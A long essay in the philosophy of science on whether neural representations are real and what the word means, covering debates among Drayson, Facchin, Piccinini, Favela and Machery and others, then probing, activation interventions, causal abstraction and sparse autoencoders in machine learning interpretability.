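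Drayson objects that these experimenters manipulated the objects, not the representations. They inferred that changing the object had altered something in the brain, which in turn altered the movement. Hacking's physicists, by contrast, manipulated the electrons themselves, spraying them onto the ball to change its charge. Someone who doesn't believe in representations can accept everything in Nanay's experiments, including that neural activity connects what people see to how they move. I think Drayson's objection succeeds.

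Drayson acknowledges that it does not apply to Salzman's monkeys, because the experimenters acted on the cells themselves, with specific and measurable effects on behaviour. She allows that this may justify realism about something, but asks what they manipulated. We know what it means to change a cell's firing rate. To say that they changed a representation of leftward motion, we must also know that the firing rate stands for leftward motion, and this requires a theory of content. Drayson applies the philosopher Matthias Egg's distinction between properties that instruments can detect, such as firing, and properties that only a theoretical model attributes to a thing, such as content. The experiments therefore support realism about neurons and their firing, but not about representations as such.

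Drayson adds a less convincing argument. On Nanay's version of entity realism, experiments give us theory-free knowledge only of particular instances, such as this current affecting this cell. A representational vehicle is a type of state, which can occur many times, so Drayson concludes that experiments cannot establish it without theory. But electrons are a type too, so the argument, if it worked, would also count against Hacking's own example. It therefore can't show that representations are a special case.

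Thomson and Piccinini describe another experiment that comes closer to spraying. Researchers tagged the cells that were active while an animal explored a chamber. Later they used light to switch those cells on while shocking the animal's foot. When they put the animal back in the chamber, it froze with fear, although nobody had ever shocked it there. The researchers were certainly using the cells as a tool, and it is natural to say that they had activated a memory of the chamber and attached fear to it.

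A sceptic can describe the same result without mentioning memory. The chamber excites certain cells, the researchers linked the firing of those cells to a shock, and so the chamber now causes freezing. This description also predicts where the animal will freeze. In the monkey experiment, the experimenters could use the direction that made the cells fire most to predict which way the answers would shift. Neither prediction depended on deciding what the firing was about. So, as Drayson says, even the best interventions give strong evidence about causes but leave open a further question about content.

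### Facchin looks for a map

Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, tests the claim that neural representations are observed. He targets philosophers, including Piccinini, who think that brain mechanisms contain structural representations, which work like maps. These philosophers want a representation's content to play a causal role inside a mechanism. A map seems to allow this, because the layout that guides the traveller also determines which place it represents. Facchin argues that if such maps are working parts of the brain, scientists should be able to find them as they find other parts.

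He adopts a standard analysis with four conditions. The vehicle must have the same structure as its target, this similarity must guide action, it must be able to guide action even when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect errors. The vehicle has the same structure as the target if each relevant part of the vehicle corresponds to one part of the target, and a relation between the vehicle's parts matches a relation between the target's parts. On a road map, for example, each dot stands for one town, and a dot further left stands for a town further west.

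A single neuron's response fails the first condition because it has no obvious parts. No neuroscientist claims that the first impulse in a burst stands for the left end of a line and the next for the middle. Facchin thinks such a response is more like a detector.

The orderly layouts in the cortex look more promising. Neighbouring points in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points on the retina, and a strip of cortex that receives signals from the skin is laid out roughly like a body. Facchin replies that we can see the resemblance, but the brain may not use it. If someone rearranged the neurons but kept all their connections, the animal would presumably behave as before.

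He supports this with an experiment in which researchers fitted rats with infrared sensors facing in all directions and connected the sensors to the part of the cortex that maps the body. The connections followed the body's layout in only some of the rats. Those rats learned faster, but all of the rats eventually learned to distinguish the infrared lights about equally well.

Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study for the opposite purpose. They point out that when researchers scrambled the connections *after* a rat had learned to use the sensors, it became disoriented. The two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a rat needs a stable correspondence between places and cells, but that the cells don't need to be arranged like the places. This counts against the idea that the layout itself does the representing, though it fits Thomson and Piccinini's criteria quite well. (Facchin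 acknowledges that changing the connections also changed which sensor each cell received signals from, so the study was not a pure test of layout.)

Facchin's other objection to cortical maps is that cells don't correspond one-to-one to things in the world. The response of a cell in MT depends on the direction of a moving object, but also on its position, size, speed and depth. Place cells in the hippocampus respond to smells and the timing of events as well as to places. We could tolerate a road map on which one dot stood for both Paris and Rome, but it would not be a map if nearly every dot stood for more than one place.

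This seems too demanding. Two cells that each respond to a different mixture of direction and depth could together determine both, much as two equations can determine two unknowns. Facchin discusses something similar, the whole range of responses that a brain region can produce. He accepts that this range can match the structure of a set of stimuli, so that similar stimuli get similar responses. But a region produces its different responses at different times, and he argues that things which never exist together cannot be parts of one vehicle. That is a good objection if a structural representation has to be a single object like a paper map, but it is not clear why it should have to be.

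Piccinini uses a looser definition in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*. He defines structural representations as systems of internal states that vary with outside targets, are causally connected to them, can occur when the targets are absent, and can guide behaviour. This definition does not require one-to-one correspondence. When a reader asked what representations are like, Piccinini answered that there are surely "partial isomorphisms" between sensory representations and stimuli, meaning that their structures partly match. He added that representations are usually spread over many neurons.

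Neuroscientists have found structural representations in many parts of the brain by this definition, but none by Facchin's. Facchin and Piccinini rely on much the same recordings and hardly disagree about what the cells do. They disagree about what would count as observing a structural representation, which is the point of Drayson's sixth premise.

### Electrons, genes and content

Identifying an electron requires some theory, just as identifying a neural representation does. Skinner once defended the reflex by comparing it to the electron and the gene. A defender of representations could make the same comparison and argue that dependence on theory is no more a reason to distrust a term in neuroscience than in physics.

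The difference lies in whether evidence can decide between people who hold different theories. Dependence on theory is not enough to make that difference, since Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment depended on theory too. The two sides in the dispute over nerve fibres disagreed about what the fibres were like, but either side could have said what a gap between two cells would look like. Geneticists posited genes to explain patterns of inheritance before anyone knew what genes were made of. Biologists can now alter a stretch of DNA and check which protein a cell makes as a result. They still argue about what to count as a single gene, and that argument resembles the one about representation because it is partly about how to use a word. But it does not stop them from agreeing on what a particular stretch of DNA does.

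Much of what neuroscientists say about MT is equally secure. Experiments could have shown that the cells respond equally to all directions, or that the current had no effect on the monkeys' answers. Anyone with the equipment can check these results, and using it does not require accepting any view about representation. The claim that the firing carries information about direction and affects the monkey's judgment is therefore objective, both because observers can agree on it and because the evidence for it does not depend on the disputed theory. The columns of cells that respond most to the same direction are also a real division in the brain, which existed before anyone measured it.

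The further claim, that the firing is *about* motion and could misrepresent it, has a different kind of support. The rival theories of content all predict the same shift in the monkeys' answers, so a better electrode would not settle the dispute between them. In this respect, representation differs from the electron, at least for now. Representations may still be real, and a theory of content could be justified if it explained things that a purely causal account cannot.

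The dispute arises even in MT, where it is hard to think of a better candidate than motion, because Thomson and Piccinini themselves say that the area also represents depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes experiments at 102 sites in three monkeys, in which the effect of electrical current on judgments of direction depended on how strongly the cells at each site were tuned to depth. So the firing of a given cell might represent a direction, a direction at a certain depth, or nothing by itself.

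Some claims about representation are easier to test because both sides agree on what would count as evidence. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves, because there are no receptors there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the brain does not represent this gap but ignores it. Researchers later recorded from the part of a monkey's visual cortex that corresponds to the blind spot. The cells there did not respond to stimuli that fell entirely within the blind spot. With larger or moving stimuli, however, the researchers found that the cells formed an orderly map of that part of the visual field, apparently because the brain fills in the gap from what surrounds it. Thomson and Piccinini take this as evidence against Dennett, and it is, whichever theory of content turns out to be right, because his claim implied that the cortex would do nothing in particular about the blind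 spot.

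## Whether an unclear concept should be fixed, dropped or tolerated

Philosophers who write about neural representation often say they are only spelling out what neuroscientists already mean by "representation". The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery doubted that neuroscientists mean anything definite by it, and ran an experiment to find out.

### The survey

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a method that linguists call elicitation. They described a brain study and asked people whether the word "representation" applied, rather than asking them to define it. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. The survey was completed by 736 people. Favela and Machery excluded some, such as those who could not say what the survey had been about, and analysed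 the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

Each participant read about four invented studies resembling Kanwisher's work on the fusiform face area, then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the brain's response, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Two of the descriptions, that the brain "responds to" faces and that it "processes" them, mention only causes and effects. A third is that the activity "carries information" about faces. The other three, that it "represents" faces, "identifies" them or "is about" them, are what philosophers call intentional, because they imply that the activity stands for something.

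Three of the studies came in two versions, and chance decided which version a participant read.

| The two versions | Variation in answers due to the version | Variation due to the description |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron responds, or a whole brain area | 0.1% or less | 20% |
| The area responds only to faces, or to houses too | 3% | 23% |
| The response merely correlates with faces, or is also part of a larger network | 0.2% | 19% |

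The wording of the description affected answers far more than the facts about the brain did. Neuroscientists and psychologists mostly accepted the causal descriptions and the one about information. For "represents", "identifies" and "is about", their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree", and answers clustered around that average rather than splitting into two camps. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces. Neuroscientists' answers moved the same way, but the shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Yet an overwhelming majority said yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

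In the fourth study, a brain area that responds to faces also responded once to a house. Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would be willing to call this a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists were, on average, unwilling to do so. Philosophers were less unwilling.

Favela and Machery, in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, conclude that the concept of representation is both unclear and confused. They call it unclear because people who use the word have few commitments about what makes something a representation or what follows if it is one. They call it confused because people use the same word for natural signs, such as smoke from a fire, which can't misrepresent anything, and for things like maps, which can. Scientists who will not say that a brain response misrepresents anything seem to be treating representations as natural signs.

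### What the answers can show

The survey is good evidence that scientists find causal descriptions easier to accept than intentional ones. The answers in the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. "Neither agree nor disagree" may mean "I don't know what would make this a representation", as Favela and Machery think. It may also mean "I know what would, but you haven't told me whether it's true here." Someone who accepts Millikan's theory, for example, has a fairly precise concept, but needs to know how such responses helped the animal's ancestors before applying it. The network version gave the response a function only in a weaker sense, a causal role in a larger system. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, the philosopher Ben Baker suggests extending the survey by comparing a response that plays a part in a small process found in one species with a response that plays a part in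 a large, evolutionarily old process.

A concept can also be precise without distinguishing between a neuron and a brain area. The word "clock" is precise enough, even though it doesn't specify size.

The result about error has a similar problem. A reader of the précis said she would want to know much more about what the brain was doing before saying it was doing it wrong. According to the reply, the data cannot rule out that the response was not an error, but the fusiform face area is well known for processing faces, so responding to a house does not look like what it should be doing. The reply also notes that this role is disputed. A single stray response might also be noise.

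The participants may simply have been cautious. Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, notes that scientists may know how particular philosophers are about this word, and may hedge when philosophers ask about it. In published papers, scientists write without hesitation that the face area represents faces, and the reply to the précis's reader raises the question of why the participants were "so shy". The survey is therefore weak evidence about how scientists write. Its sample was also too small to compare different kinds of neuroscientist.

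No survey could show whether representations exist, just as no poll of chemists in the 1770s could have shown whether phlogiston existed. The survey measures only whether people agree that a term applies, and they agree less about "represents" than about "responds to."

### From reform to tolerance

In 2023 Favela and Machery wrote that scientists might reform the concept of representation or eliminate it, but did not choose between the two. They illustrated the harm an imprecise concept can do with a dispute about brain areas involved in movement and perception, which sometimes become active when people think with concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concepts, while critics say it is incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can resolve the dispute without first saying what would make the activity a representation.

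In the précis they doubt that the word can be fixed or dropped, because philosophers have little influence on how neuroscientists use it and it is too widespread to remove. They therefore add a third option, which is to tolerate the unclear concept, and take it from Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's work on the gene. Biologists have never agreed on exactly what a gene is, and this may have helped molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other.

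By 2025 Machery and Favela disagreed. In a debate that Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, Machery said he had come to value loose concepts, because ideas often pass from one field to another when people use a word in slightly different senses. He had also looked for successful reforms of scientific concepts and found few that lasted, since users soon ignored or altered the new definition. Rosa Cao, a neuroscientist turned philosopher, suggested temperature as a success. Machery agreed, but pointed out that the reform took hundreds of years. Favela still wanted to get rid of "representation" and asked why people don't just say which specific thing they mean.

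A loosely defined word does little harm unless a conclusion depends on it, as in the dispute about concepts and movement. Machery may be right that science gains more from loose concepts than it loses, but he himself calls this a gamble, and nobody has yet measured the gains or losses.

### Krakauer's two kinds of representation

In a commentary, the neuroscientist John Krakauer calls tolerance "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation".

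Krakauer explained in the debate that people can imagine a shape and change it in their heads, or plan a route and then draw it for someone. He also treats stroke patients and has seen brain injuries take away such abilities while leaving language intact, so he has no doubt that mental representations exist. But neuroscientists also use "representation" for neural activity that carries information about a stimulus. Because the word is the same, a correlation between firing and a stimulus can look like the start of an explanation of thought.

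Krakauer's best example is the stretch reflex. Sherrington did not describe the sense organ inside a muscle as representing the muscle's position, but when researchers find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a task that requires thought, they call it a representation. If Krakauer is right, scientists choose the word because of the topic they are studying, even when the evidence is of the same kind. Machery replied that someone could test this prediction by counting how often papers on different parts of the nervous system use the word.

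This diagnosis is more convincing than Krakauer's alternative. He once said that representation is a "conscious, overt moment of use", so a memory is not a representation until someone recalls it. Machery objected that a map of Paris buried in a garden is still a map of Paris. Krakauer also accepts unconscious representations, which is hard to reconcile with his definition. His work with William Ramsey is easier to apply. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that a purely causal explanation often predicts and explains just as much as one that posits a representation. They want scientists to require further evidence before positing one, such as evidence of how higher-level computations use the state.

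Cao shares Krakauer's worry but doesn't want to take the word away from neuroscientists. She thinks its different uses can coexist as long as nobody slides from one to another and claims an explanation they don't yet have, though she admits this may be hard in practice. *What are we talking about?*, an essay by researchers who disagree among themselves, describes uses ranging from a simple correlation with a stimulus to a model of the world that works offline.

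### Other jobs for a concept

Richmond argues that scientists' inability to say which brain states are representations doesn't show that the concept is useless. Some researchers study misinformation with epidemiologists' models without thinking that it is literally a virus. Others use the mathematics of fluids to study traffic, and a survey asking them whether a traffic jam is a fluid would not show whether the comparison is useful.

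In a longer paper, *Experimental philosophy of science*, Richmond lists other things a concept can do, such as direct attention, suggest questions and help laboratories understand each other's work. In 1699, for instance, John Craig built a theory of probability out of Newton's physics, with "velocities of suspicion" moving through a space of degrees of belief. Richmond would like experiments to test what scientists can do with a concept. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has done something similar with the concept of function. She described a simple system to some people by what its parts were for and to others by how they worked, and the two groups then made different judgments about what had caused what. One could also give two groups of neuroscientists the same recordings, describe the recordings as representations to only one group, and compare the groups' hypotheses.

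Richmond is right that the survey doesn't show the concept to be useless. But the comparison with viruses is imperfect, because people who borrow the epidemiologists' models readily say that misinformation isn't really a virus, while neuroscientists seldom add that MT doesn't really represent motion. If "representation" is a borrowed tool, neuroscientists can keep using it and give up the literal claim. Even a very useful concept may not mark a real division, as phlogiston shows. Richmond does not defend the concept of representation, and leaves the question of whether it is worth keeping to future research.

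In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta leaves aside whether neural representations exist and describes one way that talking about them may help neuroscientists. When a cell in the primary visual cortex fires, the causes include impulses from other cells, whatever made those cells fire, changes in the retina, and the edge of the object the animal is looking at. Researchers who want to know how an animal copes with its surroundings care mostly about the edge. By saying that the cell *represents* the edge, they can concentrate on that cause and skip the steps in between.

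Chirimuuta compares this with a distinction the biologist Ernst Mayr drew. A warbler starts migrating on a certain day because its hormone levels have changed. To explain why warblers migrate at all, a biologist points to the food at their destination and leaves out the many changes in anatomy and physiology through which natural selection worked.

Her account explains why the word is so popular although few of its users can define it, since people can take the shortcut without a theory of content. But "responds to edges" skips the same steps, and the survey's participants were happier with descriptions of that kind. Chirimuuta answers that a representation, unlike a response, can be of something that doesn't exist, as a picture can show an imaginary face. That matters for memory and imagination, but less for a cell that fires at an edge in front of the animal. Researchers also have to know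 where the shortcut should stop. With the retina, they have to decide that light matters and pressure doesn't before they can skip to the light. As with Sherrington's simple reflex, they should be able to put back what they left out, for example by saying what happens when one of the skipped steps goes wrong.

### Waiting for a theory

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that nobody can remove the ambiguity yet. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

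1. Scientists use concepts to look for new knowledge as well as to label what they already know.
2. What defines such a concept is partly its goal, meaning the kind of knowledge it is supposed to help produce.
3. The main goal of "neural representation" is to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and make decisions.
4. Nobody knows what form a successful explanation will take. It may depend on single neurons, on processes that unfold over time, or on whole networks. Nobody knows which features of the environment will matter either, and "working memory" and "decision-making" are themselves imprecise.
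5. So nobody can say in advance which properties of the brain are candidates for being representations.
6. Philosophical analysis therefore can't make the concept precise on its own, and scientists have to tolerate the ambiguity while experiments gradually reduce it.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's defence of ambiguity differs from Machery's defence of loose concepts. They accept that ambiguity may have benefits, but they say that these do not justify it, because nobody has explained how to tell when the benefits outweigh the harm. They defend it because they see no alternative at this stage. They still reject uses of the word that serve only someone's career.

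The fourth premise is hard to dispute. Mace finds in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that even the vehicles are undertheorized, and that researchers may use the term loosely for neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes. The conclusion is less secure, because ignorance about the final theory explains why a field has several concepts of representation but doesn't prevent a laboratory from saying which one it uses. Psychologists who studied implicit memory began with a definition they expected to revise, and neuroscientists could do the same.

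An anonymous commenter on the article raises a different objection, asking how scientists will recognise success if the goal that defines the concept remains unspecified. Part of the answer is that the goal is specified to some extent. If one account of memory lets researchers predict what an animal will forget and another doesn't, they can tell which is better without knowing what form the final theory will take. The people who improved thermometers likewise recognised progress before they knew what heat was.

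However, that would be success in explaining memory. If the best explanation turned out to mention only causes and information, scientists would have reached the goal, but they could say either that they had discovered what representations are or that they had learned to do without them. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa do not say how to choose between these descriptions.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa end with a comparison to homology, another imprecise concept. Biologists call two parts homologous when they are in some sense the same part in different species, like a human arm and a bat's wing. They quote the biologist Günter Wagner, who warns that an early definition has "the unfortunate effect of suggesting precision where there is none". The history of homology partly supports them. Anatomists identified homologous parts by their position and connections before Darwin explained the similarities by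 common descent, and biologists still argue about how to define the concept.

Anatomists before Darwin agreed about many clear cases of homology, which gave him something to explain. But when Favela and Machery asked scientists about one of the best-known candidates for a representation in the human brain, most would not commit themselves. Evidence about ancestry can also settle many disputes about homology, whereas rival theories of representational content mostly predict the same recordings.

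The comment draws a sharper contrast, arguing that homology is a purely biological concept, whereas "neural representation" brings meaning into a description of causes, so more experiments could never clarify it. That conclusion is premature, because Millikan and others try to explain meaning in biological terms, and nobody has shown that they must fail. The comparison with homology shows that a concept can be useful long before anyone defines it well, but it doesn't guarantee that "representation" will turn out like "homology" rather than "phlogiston".

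### What a laboratory should write

Suppose a laboratory finds an area in monkeys' brains where the cells fire more for faces than for houses. Silencing the cells makes the monkeys worse at telling faces apart. Now and then the cells also fire strongly at a house. Everyone in this debate could accept a results section that reported these findings in these words. For the title and the discussion, their positions suggest different advice:

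| | Advice to the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Favela | Do not write "represents" at all. |
| Machery | "Represents faces" is fine, even without a definition. |
| Krakauer | Write that the activity carries information about faces, and keep "representation" for abilities such as imagining a face. |
| Cao | Write "represents faces" if you make clear in what sense, and do not suggest that you have explained how monkeys think about faces. |
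| Baker | Write "represents faces" only if evidence or shared assumptions support more than a causal role. Evolution, development and learning all bear on this. |
| Richmond | Find out whether the word helps you or your readers to do anything. |
| Chirimuuta | "Represents faces" is a convenient way to leave out the steps between the face and the firing. |
| Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa | Write "represents faces" if you are trying to explain how monkeys recognise them, and expect the meaning to change. |

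The choice matters most for the response to the house. If the laboratory follows Favela, it reports only that the cells fired. If it follows Baker, it may call the response a mistake, but only after giving reasons to think that the cells are there to detect faces. If it follows Machery and writes "represents" without explanation, readers cannot tell whether it is calling the response a mistake.

The laboratory could solve this problem by adding one sentence to say whether "represents" means only that the firing carries information about faces, or that the cells have the function of detecting faces and responded to the house in error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Richmond, 2026) classifies the ways researchers use the word, so they need not invent their own terms. Cao had told the debate that the classification was forthcoming from a group she belongs to. The added sentence can be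 provisional, so even researchers who think a proper definition must wait can write one. If someone later discovers that the cells respond to any round object, readers will know whether the paper was wrong about the cells' function or only incomplete.

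## Representation in machine learning models

Neuroscientists who call a cell's firing a representation disagree about what the word adds to the recorded data. Machine learning engineers usually mean something simpler by the word, so it causes them less trouble. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the engineering sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation.

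A language model, for example, turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. Each layer of the network computes new vectors from those of the layer before, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for every possible next word. The numbers at each stage are the model's activations, and engineers call any of these vectors a representation of the text so far. A list of a thousand numbers defines a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, so people also speak of "activation space" and of directions in it.

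Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can check its representations in this sense, though companies keep the weights of many leading models private. With the weights, a researcher can run the same sentence through the model again and get the same activations, apart from small rounding errors. The researcher can also save every activation, copy it into another run, or change a single number and see what happens. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. Newsome and colleagues, for example, could not tell exactly which cells their current had excited.

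Machine learning therefore shows how much of the dispute about neural representation was due to poor instruments. Drayson's doubts about brain scans don't apply to a network whose activations have all been recorded. Her other premises still apply, because a researcher needs criteria for showing that a particular activation represents something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that some researchers call any intermediate pattern of activation a representation, whether or not it has a clear content. This usage is safe in the same way as Skinner's definition of the reflex, but it makes every activation a representation, even in an untrained network, so calling an activation a representation gives no information about what it does.

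Williams and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers use "feature" both for the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and for its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. As a result, someone who has found a vehicle can seem to have found its content too. Researchers with full access to a model can easily record and alter vehicles, but they still have to argue for a content from indirect evidence.

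### What a probe shows

To test whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, researchers can record the model's activations for many sentences, label each sentence, and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, they may conclude that the model encodes grammatical number. But if the probe can tell from the activations which word the model has just processed, it may simply have memorised which words are plural.

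Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained the same kind of probe on a meaningless control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, "keys" might always be a 1 and "cabinet" always a 0. Because no rule of language connects these labels, a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

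Here are two invented probes for grammatical number. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe A** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| **Probe B** | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Probe A has the higher accuracy, at 0.90, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its accuracy shows little about how the model handles grammatical number (singular or plural). Probe B can hardly memorise labels, so its accuracy of 0.88 probably depends on something in the activations that correlates with grammatical number.

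Hewitt and Liang found a contrast of this kind when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivity, the gap between real and random scores, is 26.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second. Linear probes were also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer better represents parts of speech. The answer depends on whether "better" means higher accuracy or higher selectivity.

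The control task has assumptions of its own. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that it looks nothing like language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising, not necessarily that it is good at reading activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. Another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the premise that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The activations carry information about which word the model is processing,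 which helps with random labels too.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A similar check was needed in Pohl and colleagues' example of ripe red apples.

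The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the information can be read from the representation, but it doesn't follow that the model uses it. Like the decoders that read touch from a rat's visual cortex, a probe can find information that may play no part in behaviour.

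### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene on it. An experiment on grammatical number might go like this:

1. Record the activations at one layer for many sentences with singular subjects and many with plural ones.
2. Subtract the average for the singular sentences from the average for the plural ones. The difference is a direction in activation space.
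3. Give the model a new sentence that begins "The key to the cabinet", and add this direction to its activations at that layer.
4. See whether the model now prefers "are" to "is" as the next word, and whether it otherwise continues as before.

If changing the activations along this direction changes the model's choice of verb, those activations help to cause the choice. The experiment resembles the stimulation of motion-sensitive cells in monkeys, except that the researcher knows exactly which numbers changed and by how much. Hacking held that something is real if you can use it as a tool, and by that standard the direction is real.

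A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common assumptions of such methods: that a concept corresponds to a linear direction, that the direction is the same in every context and throughout a text, that it sits in a single layer, and that it does not depend on interactions between layers. If any of these assumptions is false, the intervention may fail even though the model uses grammatical number. The survey adds that a concept may have more than one representation.

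Some researchers want to test a whole algorithm instead of one direction, and use a framework called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. For example, researchers might study how a model completes "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One hypothesis is that the model first computes whether the giver was named first or second, and then produces the other name. To test this, researchers run the model on a second sentence in which the first-named person is the giver. They copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds this intermediate result into the run on the first sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now produce "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce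 the output the algorithm predicts.

To decide which part of the activations holds the intermediate result, the researchers first need a map from the activations to the steps of the algorithm. The map might pick out individual neurons or, more flexibly, directions in activation space, and most work allows nothing more complicated. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

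They proved that with no limit on the map, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. No layer may lose information about the input, every possible output must be reachable from every layer, the set of inputs must be countable, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, this works because if a layer preserves everything about the input, some function of its activations will give any intermediate result the algorithm needs. And if every output is reachable, some change to the activations will produce any answer the algorithm predicts. A complicated enough map can use both facts to match the algorithm to the network, however the network computes its answers.

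The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some by training. They used Pythia language models of several sizes. Only the larger ones had learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango, yet flexible maps matched the algorithm to all of them. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The most flexible map also reached over 80% for an untrained small network on a simpler task, checking whether two pairs of inputs are alike.

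A network with random weights hasn't learned any algorithm, so the algorithm must come from the map. Chadwick exposed the same kind of fault when he blocked the particles and Pettersson's assistants kept reporting flashes. Anyone can repeat the swaps and get the same high accuracy, but that accuracy is not evidence about how the network works.

The result does not discredit every intervention. Adding one fixed direction leaves the researcher very little room to build the solution into the intervention. Linear maps also did much better in these experiments. They came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and the quality of the match roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. The flexible maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. A map that works on new names but not on a random network has passed two tests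 it could easily have failed.

Still, restricting the map to directions assumes that networks store information along directions, which is disputed. Sutter and colleagues describe three hypotheses, on which networks encode information in single neurons, in linear directions, or in more complicated shapes. They ask what we can learn about these hypotheses from methods that assume one of them. In Kosso's terms, the evidence from such methods isn't yet independent of the disputed theory. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of how linear maps tracked training, but they say they cannot justify this formally and note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. They advise deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect linear encoding.

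### Features found without labels

Researchers using a probe must decide in advance which property to look for, so they cannot find one they have not thought of. A sparse autoencoder seems to avoid this problem because it is trained without labels. This second network learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together directions from a long list, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at the texts for which each direction is most active and name the direction after what those texts seem to have in common. The model's own concepts can seem to have emerged without anyone imposing a theory on them.

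In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against a broader version of this hope, the "theory-free ideal". A report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as looking for patterns in a large data set without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know. Andrews replies that any inference from data to a general conclusion must start from assumptions. In machine learning, people make these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Researchers who ignore these choices tend to mistake statistical artefacts for structure and their own arbitrary decisions for discoveries.

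Andrews writes about science done with machine learning, not about sparse autoencoders, but researchers who use sparse autoencoders also make assumptions. They assume that activations are sums of directions and that only a few directions matter at once. They also choose the layer, the texts and how many directions to list. Williams and colleagues describe one consequence, known as feature splitting. Depending on these choices, the method yields fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. A short list might contain a single direction for dogs, while a longer one has separate directions for puppies, working dogs and dogs in cartoons.

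Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) take a more moderate view in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They think scientists can build and train a model fairly independently of the theories of the field they use it in, but need those theories to apply and interpret it. They use "theory" more narrowly than Andrews does, to mean the knowledge of a particular field, so the two positions are closer than they look. Their distinction fits sparse autoencoders well. Researchers can train one without any view about dogs or about whether models have concepts, but to name a direction "dogs" they have to judge what the texts that activate it have in common, and someone else could read the same texts and name it "pets".

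Feature splitting worries many researchers because they expect a network to have one correct set of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that such a set exists, and suggest judging a way of dividing a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and control the network's behavior. Biologists similarly study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one.

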